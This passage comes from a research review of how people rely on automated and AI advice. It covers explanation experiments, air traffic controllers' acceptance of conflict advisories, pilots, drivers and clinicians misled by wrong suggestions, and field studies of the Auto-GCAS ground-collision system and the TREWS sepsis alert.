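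Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how the human-AI combinations performed, but the type of task did. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, but that gain was not statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the average is weak evidence about that arrangement.

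### Repeating the work with newer AI

Much of this evidence comes from older AI. Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model much weaker than current ones, and most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. The Buçinca and Vasconcelos studies used simulated AI, so the age of a model doesn't directly affect their results, but the explanations in those studies were much simpler than the fluent arguments a current model can write.

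The main result of the meta-analysis has held up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. By October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without outliers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers were probably out of date by the time it appeared.

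In the new analysis, unlike the earlier one, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. That doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, because an explanation that merely persuades people to follow a better AI would have the same effect. Dividing the work between people and AI was also associated with larger improvements over people alone, and with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these associations don't establish causation, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

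Experiments with large language models have also found that explanations persuade people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw only the AI's predictions could somewhat distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and followed the accurate ones more often. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones.

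*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check information that an AI had extracted from documents. Participants received the full source text, retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. With the explanations, participants made quick judgements but were less likely to detect errors.

Showing sources seems more promising, as the verification theory would predict. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent. The same review describes an experiment in which Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that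 implied the answer without stating it. Among 400 participants, each method reduced overreliance in some situations, but none generally helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

### Disclosing limitations

Another approach is to tell people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 members of the British public, who each assessed 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Participants saw the AI's cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. One group had also learned that small changes to an image, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the AI's output.

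The warning changed how people rated individual predictions, but not consistently, and it had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because participants could learn from the scores and maps but did not find out whether each prediction had been correct.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. Which set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their case-by-case trust was from the AI's measured performance, while the introductory information added about 3%. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, because if the AI is right more often in one set of cases than in another, the gap between trust and performance will differ even if people trust it equally in both. The set of cases explained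 only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

### AI that corrects an expert

AI can also check a person's advice instead of giving its own. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 157 online participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Either an AI caught the error, automatically or at the adviser's request, or the adviser found it by consulting a rule book without AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

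Participants trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use them again. The AI gained no significant trust from correcting the error, and its involvement did not significantly change how much trust the adviser lost. A hospital that adds an AI check to its doctors' decisions may therefore prevent errors without making patients trust either the doctors or the AI more. Kim and colleagues had only about 26 people in each version, so they could have missed a modest effect. The AI was never wrong, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI wrongly corrects good advice.

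### From online tasks to safety-critical work

Most of these participants were members of the public, who may be worse than professionals at checking advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals know better what a correct answer looks like, but they may have firm habits and less time to study an explanation.

The stakes were low as well. The maze experiment with bonuses suggests that people check more carefully when a correct answer is worth more to them, so a controller might follow bad advice less often than an online worker would. But checking is also harder in a busy control room. The experiment offered 50 cents for a correct maze, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger when lives are at risk and several pilots are waiting for instructions.

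Participants also used the AI systems only briefly. Bansal and colleagues' review tasks took an average of 13 minutes, Buçinca and colleagues' study took about 15, and Kim and colleagues' participants completed a single planning session. Over months of use, people might learn which explanations to take seriously, or they might stop reading explanations.

The AI was also wrong unusually often, with error rates between 16% and 35% in the experiments by Bansal, Buçinca and Vasconcelos and their colleagues. A system in an air traffic control centre would have to be far more reliable. The people who saw the path turn blue caught every error when one answer in five was wrong, but a controller may go months without seeing a bad sequence and must still be checking when one appears.

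## Experiments with pilots, controllers, drivers and radiologists

Professional operators should be better than online volunteers at catching bad advice, but their work habits may lead them to reject good advice. Experiments with controllers, pilots and doctors have found both effects to some degree, although experience protects people from a machine's errors less than one might hope.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

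Controllers may reject an automated solution because it isn't how they would have solved the problem. To keep two aircraft apart, a program might choose the shortest detour, while a controller might turn one aircraft behind the other because that needs less monitoring afterwards. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a machine's apparent way of solving problems matches a person's. Developers had tried to build programs that imitate controllers but could never guarantee a match, so the three researchers used recordings of the controllers themselves.

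*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of only 2.5 years' experience, first separated aircraft by hand in simulated traffic. About two weeks later, they handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half the advisories repeated the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently but safely. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

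Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advisories based on their own solutions and 56.6% of those based on a colleague's, and they responded about a second faster to their own. They still rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256, so they would probably reject many advisories even from a machine that copied their solutions exactly.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, perhaps because busy controllers did not evaluate them fully. If a controller didn't answer within fifteen seconds, the advisory lapsed under one setting (level 5 on the scale of automation) and took effect under the other (level 6). The setting made no detectable difference, since controllers usually answered in five or six seconds.

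Every advisory would have kept the aircraft apart, and the controllers knew this. When they refused one, they were therefore expressing a preference, so the experiment measured acceptance rather than appropriate reliance. Matching advisories to a controller could even do harm, because the program would also copy the controller's mistakes.

### Why they refused

The controllers may have distrusted machines, misunderstood the display or changed their minds. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations with fourteen Swedish participants in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from a machine in some runs and from another controller in others. They accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the stated source could have made little difference to acceptance, but they rated the advice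 as slightly safer when it supposedly came from a controller.

The other nine participants, all trainees, used two displays, one of which showed more clearly which aircraft caused a conflict. They preferred the clearer display but accepted the same share of advisories with each. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that didn't.

The records from Shannon support the third explanation. In the manual sessions, each controller had faced each of four conflicts four times, in disguised form. For one conflict, the group produced 32 different solutions in 63 attempts. Only one of the sixteen controllers moved the same aircraft in the same way at least three times out of four. The controllers' solutions varied this much within about two hours. Some of the replays were also inexact, because the researchers had averaged several of a controller's attempts.

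Westin concludes that controllers are consistent in their broad plans but disagree with each other. The figures for the broadest choice, which aircraft goes first, support this less than they seem to. Westin counts controllers as consistent if they made the same choice in at least three of four attempts. Suppose that nobody had a personal style, and that every attempt was a random draw with a probability *p* of the more common order. The share of controllers who would count as consistent is then

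p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³

| Conflict | Attempts with the more common order | Consistent controllers | Expected without personal styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 63% | 44% | 68% |
| 3 | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Overall, the controllers were no more consistent than would be expected by chance. In the first and fourth conflicts, nearly everyone chose the same order because the traffic favoured it. The results for the Swedish participants were similar. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, gave them the same conflict between two identical aircraft four times. Eight of the fourteen showed little sign of a fixed preference, moving one aircraft first in two attempts and the other first in the remaining two.

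This also casts some doubt on the original result. If personal styles are weak, a controller's own solution will usually be a common one. The colleague's solution, which the researchers chose because it was different, will more often be unusual. Controllers may therefore have preferred common solutions to unusual ones, rather than their own to other people's.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

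Westin, Borst and colleagues later separated these possibilities in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* by comparing advice based on each controller's habits with advice based on the group's. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The controllers solved 36 conflicts by hand, then returned weeks later to supervise a program. Its advice followed their own pattern or their group's, or came from an algorithm that looked for the best solution regardless of anyone's preferences.

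No kind of advice did best in every scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice and rated it closer to their own way of working than the personal advice was. Controllers liked the group advice least in one Swedish scenario and the optimised advice least in the other. The personal advice may not have been very personal, because it was based on only six earlier attempts at each conflict and most controllers had varied their solutions.

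The distance that the advice would leave between the two aircraft predicted controllers' responses better. Controllers whose own margins were close to the algorithm's generally responded better to its advice. The researchers also varied how much the display explained, from a bare heading to a picture of the unsafe headings with a written reason. Explaining more did not raise acceptance and, if anything, lowered it. With more detail, controllers could see when the advice would leave a gap they would not have chosen. As Westin and colleagues say, transparency is meant to help operators decide well, whether or not they agree with the advice, so lower acceptance does not mean that it failed.

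They suggest letting controllers adjust some settings, such as the gap, in an otherwise optimised system. This looks more practical than modelling each controller and would probably cause less trouble at a change of shift, when the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing.

### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct several uncrewed aircraft at once. If one aircraft fails, the pilot may lose trust in all of them, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested for this effect with thirteen experienced fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot flew six scenarios, monitoring four uncrewed aircraft for errors and choosing one to strike a ground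 target. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft was unreliable. This increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other aircraft. Giving the aircraft different names and supposed capabilities had no clear effect either.

By contrast, Biswas and colleagues' online participants let their opinion of an AI at one task affect their opinion of it at the next. Training may explain the difference, but so may the task, because the pilots were told to watch each aircraft and report anything unusual, so they knew which one was at fault. It can also be reasonable to let distrust spread. If all four aircraft run the same software and a fault in it causes one to fail, the pilot has good reason to doubt the other three.

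Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, measured how trust changed during a mission. They put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator with four uncrewed wingmen. In each of four missions, participants had to tell real air-defence targets from decoys among five contacts. The wingmen's combined sensors gave each contact a confidence score, and a score above 80% amounted to a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores accurate and others misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which prompted them after 45 seconds without a rating. They learned after each decision whether it had been right.

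Average trust was 3.82 in the missions that Scielzo and Lin class as good and 2.37 in those they class as bad. They also conclude that early recommendations anchor trust, because trust stayed high in a mission where the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad. But most were good, so the mission's overall accuracy could explain the result equally well. Both findings are also uncertain because the paper's design table contradicts its results section about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions.

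The running rating correlated fairly well (0.59) with a trust questionnaire given after each mission. It did not significantly predict how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed recommendations. The questionnaire correlated with both (0.41 and 0.48 respectively), but participants already knew how the mission had gone when they answered it, so success may have raised their trust rather than resulted from it.

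The pilots were more trusting of technology in general than the novices, scoring 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.58. They were also much older, averaging 50 years old compared with 33, so the difference may be due to age rather than flying experience. CAE, a company that makes flight simulators, ran and paid for the study.

Pilots also have to decide how closely to watch an autopilot that can fly combat manoeuvres. Smith and Schnell (2026) studied this in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. During live manoeuvres, participants did other combat tasks while autonomous agents supposedly flew the aircraft. A system for calibrating the participants' attention improved their task performance and reduced their workload. It also raised their trust, which is useful only if the autopilot is reliable.

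### Drivers taking back control

In conditional automation, a car drives itself but the driver must take over when alerted. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, studied what happens to trust when such a car fails. Fifty ordinary drivers aged 19 to 39 each completed four runs of about five minutes in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens. The car followed another vehicle at a safe distance, then began to follow too closely. In two of the runs a message told the driver to brake, and in the other two the car gave no warning. Traffic was light or heavy.

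| | Trust with a warning (1 to 7) | Trust without a warning (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

The car had the same fault in every run, but drivers trusted it more when it warned them. This seems reasonable, because a car that warns of its failures is safer to use than one that fails silently. Trust in automated driving fell over the session. Before the runs, 74% of drivers agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards only 28% did. Some loss of trust was justified, since the car had failed in every run. But no group used a fault-free car, so the simulator itself may have caused part of the fall.

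Despite the paper's title, Correa-Jullian and colleagues analyse only trust ratings and leave crashes and reaction times for later work, so their results can't show whether drivers who trusted the car less took over sooner or more safely. They also excluded 22 of their 72 volunteers, because of simulator failures or because switching the automation back on caused faults they had not intended to study. Excluding drivers who switched a faulty system back on could have biased the sample, because those drivers may be unusually trusting.

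### Doctors given wrong advice

Radiologists provide some of the clearest evidence that experts follow a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

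| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience improved accuracy considerably when the suggestion was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. They might have made some of these errors without any advice, and the study can't rule this out because every image came with a suggestion. But accuracy fell so far from about 80% that the wrong suggestions probably caused most of the drop.

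Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even if they dislike AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as AI, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy under either label. The Swedish controllers had likewise preferred the supposedly human adviser while accepting almost everything from both.

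Fok and Weld allowed that an explanation can expose an obviously faulty AI. This helps only if the clinician notices the fault and understands what it means. Jabbour and colleagues tested something similar with 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was old, reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray recovered 2.3 points, which was not a significant improvement.

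Language models write fluently, which may make errors in their advice harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All the doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Doctors who have taken a course on AI can evidently still be misled by its errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course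 helped.

### Experts compared with lay participants

Experts and lay participants make the same kind of mistake. Buçinca and colleagues' volunteers and the inexperienced radiologists both did far worse when the AI was wrong, though the tasks differ too much to compare the figures directly. Among the radiologists, who all did the same task, long experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. This fits the verification theory, because a radiologist who has seen thousands of mammograms can better check a suggestion against the image.

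The Shannon controllers refused 34% of all advisories, even though they knew the advisories were safe, while the five experienced Swedish controllers refused 5%. Some of the Swedish controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The difference might come from local habits, the traffic or the instructions, but it is hard to tell with groups this small.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) advises against using students in place of professionals to study how controllers resolve conflicts. It cites an experiment in which undergraduates with three hours' training chose altitude changes 72% of the time, speed changes 19% and heading changes 9%. Professional controllers rarely change speeds to resolve conflicts, so the students differ from them on speed. The contrast on altitude is weaker, since two of the studies in the survey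 found that professionals also prefer altitude changes. The fourteen Swedish participants who solved the same conflict four times relied mainly on heading changes, but their simulator did not let them change altitude.

### What simulators leave out

Simulators let researchers stage failures that would be too dangerous in real traffic and show every participant the same ones. To fit these failures into an hour or two, researchers have to make them far more common than they would be at work, as in the online experiments. The car in the driving experiment failed in every run, and 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography study were wrong. People who see a system fail this often have reason to stay alert, so these experiments could understate automation bias.

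Other differences, such as the low stakes, could bias the results in the opposite direction. Controllers at work can also ask a colleague or phone the next sector. The Shannon simulation ran at four times normal speed, without wind, altitude changes or radio calls, so the controllers had less time to think but also fewer distractions. The F-16 participants learned during the mission whether each decision had been right, whereas operators often never find out.

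Simulated sessions are too short to show how trust develops over years, as pilots' trust has in the automatic system that keeps F-16s from flying into the ground.

### What small expert samples can support

Professionals are hard to recruit, so most of these studies are small. A small sample can still show that an effect exists. One very experienced radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion disproves the idea that experts never do, and 27 radiologists are plenty to detect a fall from about 80% to 20%.

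Small samples are much worse at showing that an effect is absent than that it is present. In a simple comparison of each pilot's trust under two conditions, thirteen pilots give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. A difference half that size would usually go undetected. Lyons's result therefore makes a strong pull-down effect among such pilots unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study with other people and in other fields.

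Estimates of how often operators refuse advice are similarly uncertain. The Swedish controllers refused once in twenty decisions, so their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. That range treats the decisions as independent, but they came from only five people, so the real uncertainty is greater. More sessions with the same five would do little to reduce it. Repeating the experiment at other centres would help more, and would also show how much controllers differ from place to place.

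## Field studies of systems in service

Field studies follow professionals who use a system at work, often for months or years. The system fails at its real rate, and operators hear what their colleagues think of it. Researchers can also detect slow changes, such as a loss of skill, that they would miss in an afternoon of simulator testing. However, field studies provide weaker evidence about causes than simulator studies do.

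A field study may measure adoption (whether operators use the system), trust (what they think of it) or benefit (whether fewer people come to harm), and none of these guarantees the others. Doctors may answer every alert because their hospital requires it, even if they don't trust the system. They may trust an alert that helps few patients because it mostly flags those they are already treating. A system can also save a pilot who has thought little about it.

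### A system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft moments before it would hit the ground. It is conventional automation without machine learning. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be concentrating on a target, may have lost track of which way is up, or may have fainted because acceleration in a hard turn drained blood from the brain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery.

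*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects the flight path, and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

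The engineers who designed Auto-GCAS followed three rules, in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, it must not impede the mission, and it must avoid collisions. They put collision avoidance last because pilots can switch the system off. If a rival system prevented every collision while on, but irritated pilots so much that they switched it off for a tenth of their flying, it would prevent about 90% of them. The engineers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98%, so it would do better as long as pilots left it on more than about 92% of the time.

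### The nuisance budget

Earlier ground-collision systems only warned the pilot. Many warnings came too early, so pilots turned the systems off, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot. An Air Force analysis in 2005 and 2006 found that fighters were flying into the ground at the same rate as before, even though many warning systems had been added.

The Auto-GCAS team ran test flights with Swedish partners in 1997 to find out how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to mind it. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team defined a nuisance by time, whereas previous designers had used distance above the ground. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft covers 1,320 feet at 600 mph but only 660 feet at 300 mph, so a distance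 that suits one speed is wrong for the other.

The tests showed that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still clear the ground. This 1.5-second margin, called the nuisance budget, is the same for every type of aircraft because differences in handling already affect when that last moment comes.

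The budget also limits how large the errors in the system's information can be. The terrain map, the navigation sensors and the predicted flight path all contain errors, so the system must start early enough to allow for them. It can start one second early without annoying anyone, which is enough if the errors could shift the last safe moment by one second. If they could shift it by two seconds, no setting would be both safe and free of nuisance, and the engineers would have to improve the map or the sensors.

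Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come before the 1.5-second budget begins. The arithmetic is right, but the budget is based on when pilots chose to pull up, and they may tolerate an early warning better than a system that takes control early. Briggs (2026) reports in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* that the US Navy has combined the two approaches on its older F/A-18s, with a system that warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. Testers used 16 of its 64 test flights specifically to check for false warnings and unwanted recoveries.

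### What the test pilots said

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with fifteen experimental test pilots who had flown Auto-GCAS during its development. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its wings-level 5-g pull-up was the manoeuvre they had been trained to perform. This match between the system's manoeuvre and the pilots' own resembles the strategic conformance that Westin and colleagues studied in air traffic control, although fighter pilots all learn much the same escape manoeuvre, while controllers solve conflicts in many ways.

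Pilots disagreed about the collision warning on their head-up display, the glass panel through which they look forward. When the system detects a possible collision, two chevrons appear at the left and right edges of the display, move towards each other and meet as the pull-up begins. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some pilots valued being able to see a recovery coming and pull up first themselves. Others feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who test new systems during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test them for operational use wanted them on.

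Transparency can also help pilots who want to take more risk, because the chevrons give them accurate, timely information about what Auto-GCAS is about to do. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. The engineers had assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. If pilots instead use the added safety margin to take more risk, the system will save fewer of them than its designers expect.

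Eleven of the pilots used a graph of trust against the system's capability to mark how their trust had changed. Most began with too little trust and ended just below the diagonal line that represented perfect calibration. Koltai and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn in training. However, the pilots estimated both their own trust and the system's capability, and they could see the line for perfect calibration on the graph. The result therefore shows only that they thought their trust had become well calibrated.

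Despite pilots' reputation for wanting to stay in control, 64% were comfortable with level 7 on the scale of automation, at which the machine acts and then tells the person. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels. Many pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but did not mention their own safety, even though nearly all had known someone who died in the kind of crash it is designed to prevent. Some people in the Air Force held that such crashes "weed out the weak". Rumours also spread that the system didn't work, although no aircraft that had crashed was carrying it. Such rumours can reduce trust before a pilot has flown with the system, and a laboratory study could not have picked them up.

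These pilots had helped to develop Auto-GCAS, so they may have been unusually favourable to it. Some of the researchers also worked for organisations that were leading its development. The interviews are good evidence about which features mattered to expert users, but not about how an ordinary squadron would react.

### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

The Air Force began using Auto-GCAS on F-16s in 2014. Of the 142 operational F-16 pilots who later answered an online survey, about 12% (roughly 17) had experienced an activation. For the rest, trust had to come from training, colleagues and uneventful flights. Operators normally see few activations of safety systems that act only in an emergency, which limits how well they can calibrate their trust through experience. In the survey, trust was related to the pilots themselves, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

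*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* fitted a standard model of technology acceptance to survey answers from 142 pilots. In this model, people use a technology if they find it useful, and they judge its usefulness partly by how easy it is to use. The pilots' perceived ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness. Because the answers came from a single survey, they can't show whether pilots found the system useful because it was easy to use, or called it easy to use because they already thought it useful.

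Repeated interviews can track how operators form opinions of a system. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan to follow operational pilots for four years. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. Pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree, and their trust increased when they heard that it had saved lives. They tended to blame faults on hardware, which may have protected their trust in the software whether or not they were right. Pilots also reported that activations did not harm their reputations, which the researchers had not expected.

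They also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. This makes the test pilots' worry more credible, since it now comes from people using the system in ordinary operations. But interviews can't show how much lower anyone flies. Koltai and colleagues had suggested a simulator experiment to compare the altitudes of pilots who see the chevrons with those of pilots who don't. Comparing flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction would be a more realistic test, if researchers could account for changes in missions.

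### Counting the aircraft saved

In 2022, the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist still used that count in November 2025. Lockheed Martin reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, but neither page dates its count. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite.

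Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an undisputed case. The jet, an F-22, was upside down with its nose towards the ground, flying at about 600 mph, when the software began to pull it out of its descent. It recovered about 2,600 feet above the ground.

Counting an event as a save assumes that the aircraft would have crashed without Auto-GCAS. This is unusually easy to support when the pilot is unconscious, because an aircraft in a steep dive with nobody flying it will hit the ground. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and woke during the automatic recovery, in time to pull up harder. The assumption is less certain when the pilot is conscious and might have reacted half a second later. The number of saves also leaves out any crash that happens because pilots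 fly lower with the system than they did without it. To measure the net benefit, researchers would need to compare crash rates per flight hour with and without Auto-GCAS on similar missions.

Other forces find the record convincing. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes Navy budget documents saying that an automatic ground collision avoidance system could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. The Navy now plans to install one on its newer F/A-18s. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract for F-16 equipment that detects an impending crash and takes control even if the pilot has lost consciousness.

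### What carries over to AI

Auto-GCAS solves an easier problem than most AI systems. It predicts only a few seconds ahead, using a map and the known aerodynamics of one aircraft, so engineers can estimate how large its errors may be. A landing program trained on past traffic may make errors with no known limit, and engineers then cannot check that those errors stay within the allowed margin. Auto-GCAS can also pull up, which rarely makes matters worse, whereas doctors have no equivalent safe action because unnecessary treatment can do harm.

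The method applies to other systems better than the specific numbers do. Designers can measure when skilled operators would act on their own and delay the machine's intervention until about then. For example, they could record how close two aircraft get before controllers normally step in and set the conflict alarm to match, provided this leaves controllers enough time to respond. They can also have the machine take an action that operators recognise, and let operators experience it before they depend on it. Engineers can also use a simple system like Auto-GCAS as a runtime monitor that takes over from a complex AI near a safety limit.

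### A sepsis alert that waited

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning system that also limits its interventions. It detects sepsis, a dangerous inflammatory response that spreads through the body and damages organs. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it from five years of records from three hospitals. Each alert prompts the doctor to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available.

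*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months, and all preferred it to the alert it had replaced, which applied fixed rules and often went off repeatedly for the same patient. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for a blood test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

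None of them fully understood how TREWS worked. Some thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the old alert did, but it combined many measurements and the patient's history into a risk score. The screen starred the measurements that had most influenced each alert, but clinicians had little time to explore such features. They did not expect knowing the model's reasoning in a particular case to change their decisions. They had learned to trust TREWS by seeing how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and reading about its validation. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his own. In Lee and See's terms, the clinicians' trust rested much more on performance than on process.

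The clinicians did not need an explanation of the model because they could examine the patient. The developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before issuing an alert, as doctors and the hospital's quality team had requested. A doctor who received an alert then had something definite to look for at the bedside or in the test results. Henry and colleagues think this probably contributed to trust, and they warn that doctors may reject predictions that come too early to check. Their view fits the verification theory of explanations, but no group of doctors received earlier alerts for comparison.

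Waiting may delay treatment for patients whose sepsis the model could have predicted sooner. The Auto-GCAS engineers faced a similar choice and measured how long their system could wait. The wait in TREWS was based on clinicians' feedback, so it is less clear whether it strikes the right balance between acceptance and early treatment. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert.

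The interviewees were people at one hospital who had agreed to talk. The developers had attended staff meetings there and adjusted the system in response to complaints. Most hospitals that buy an AI system will not get that much attention from its developers.

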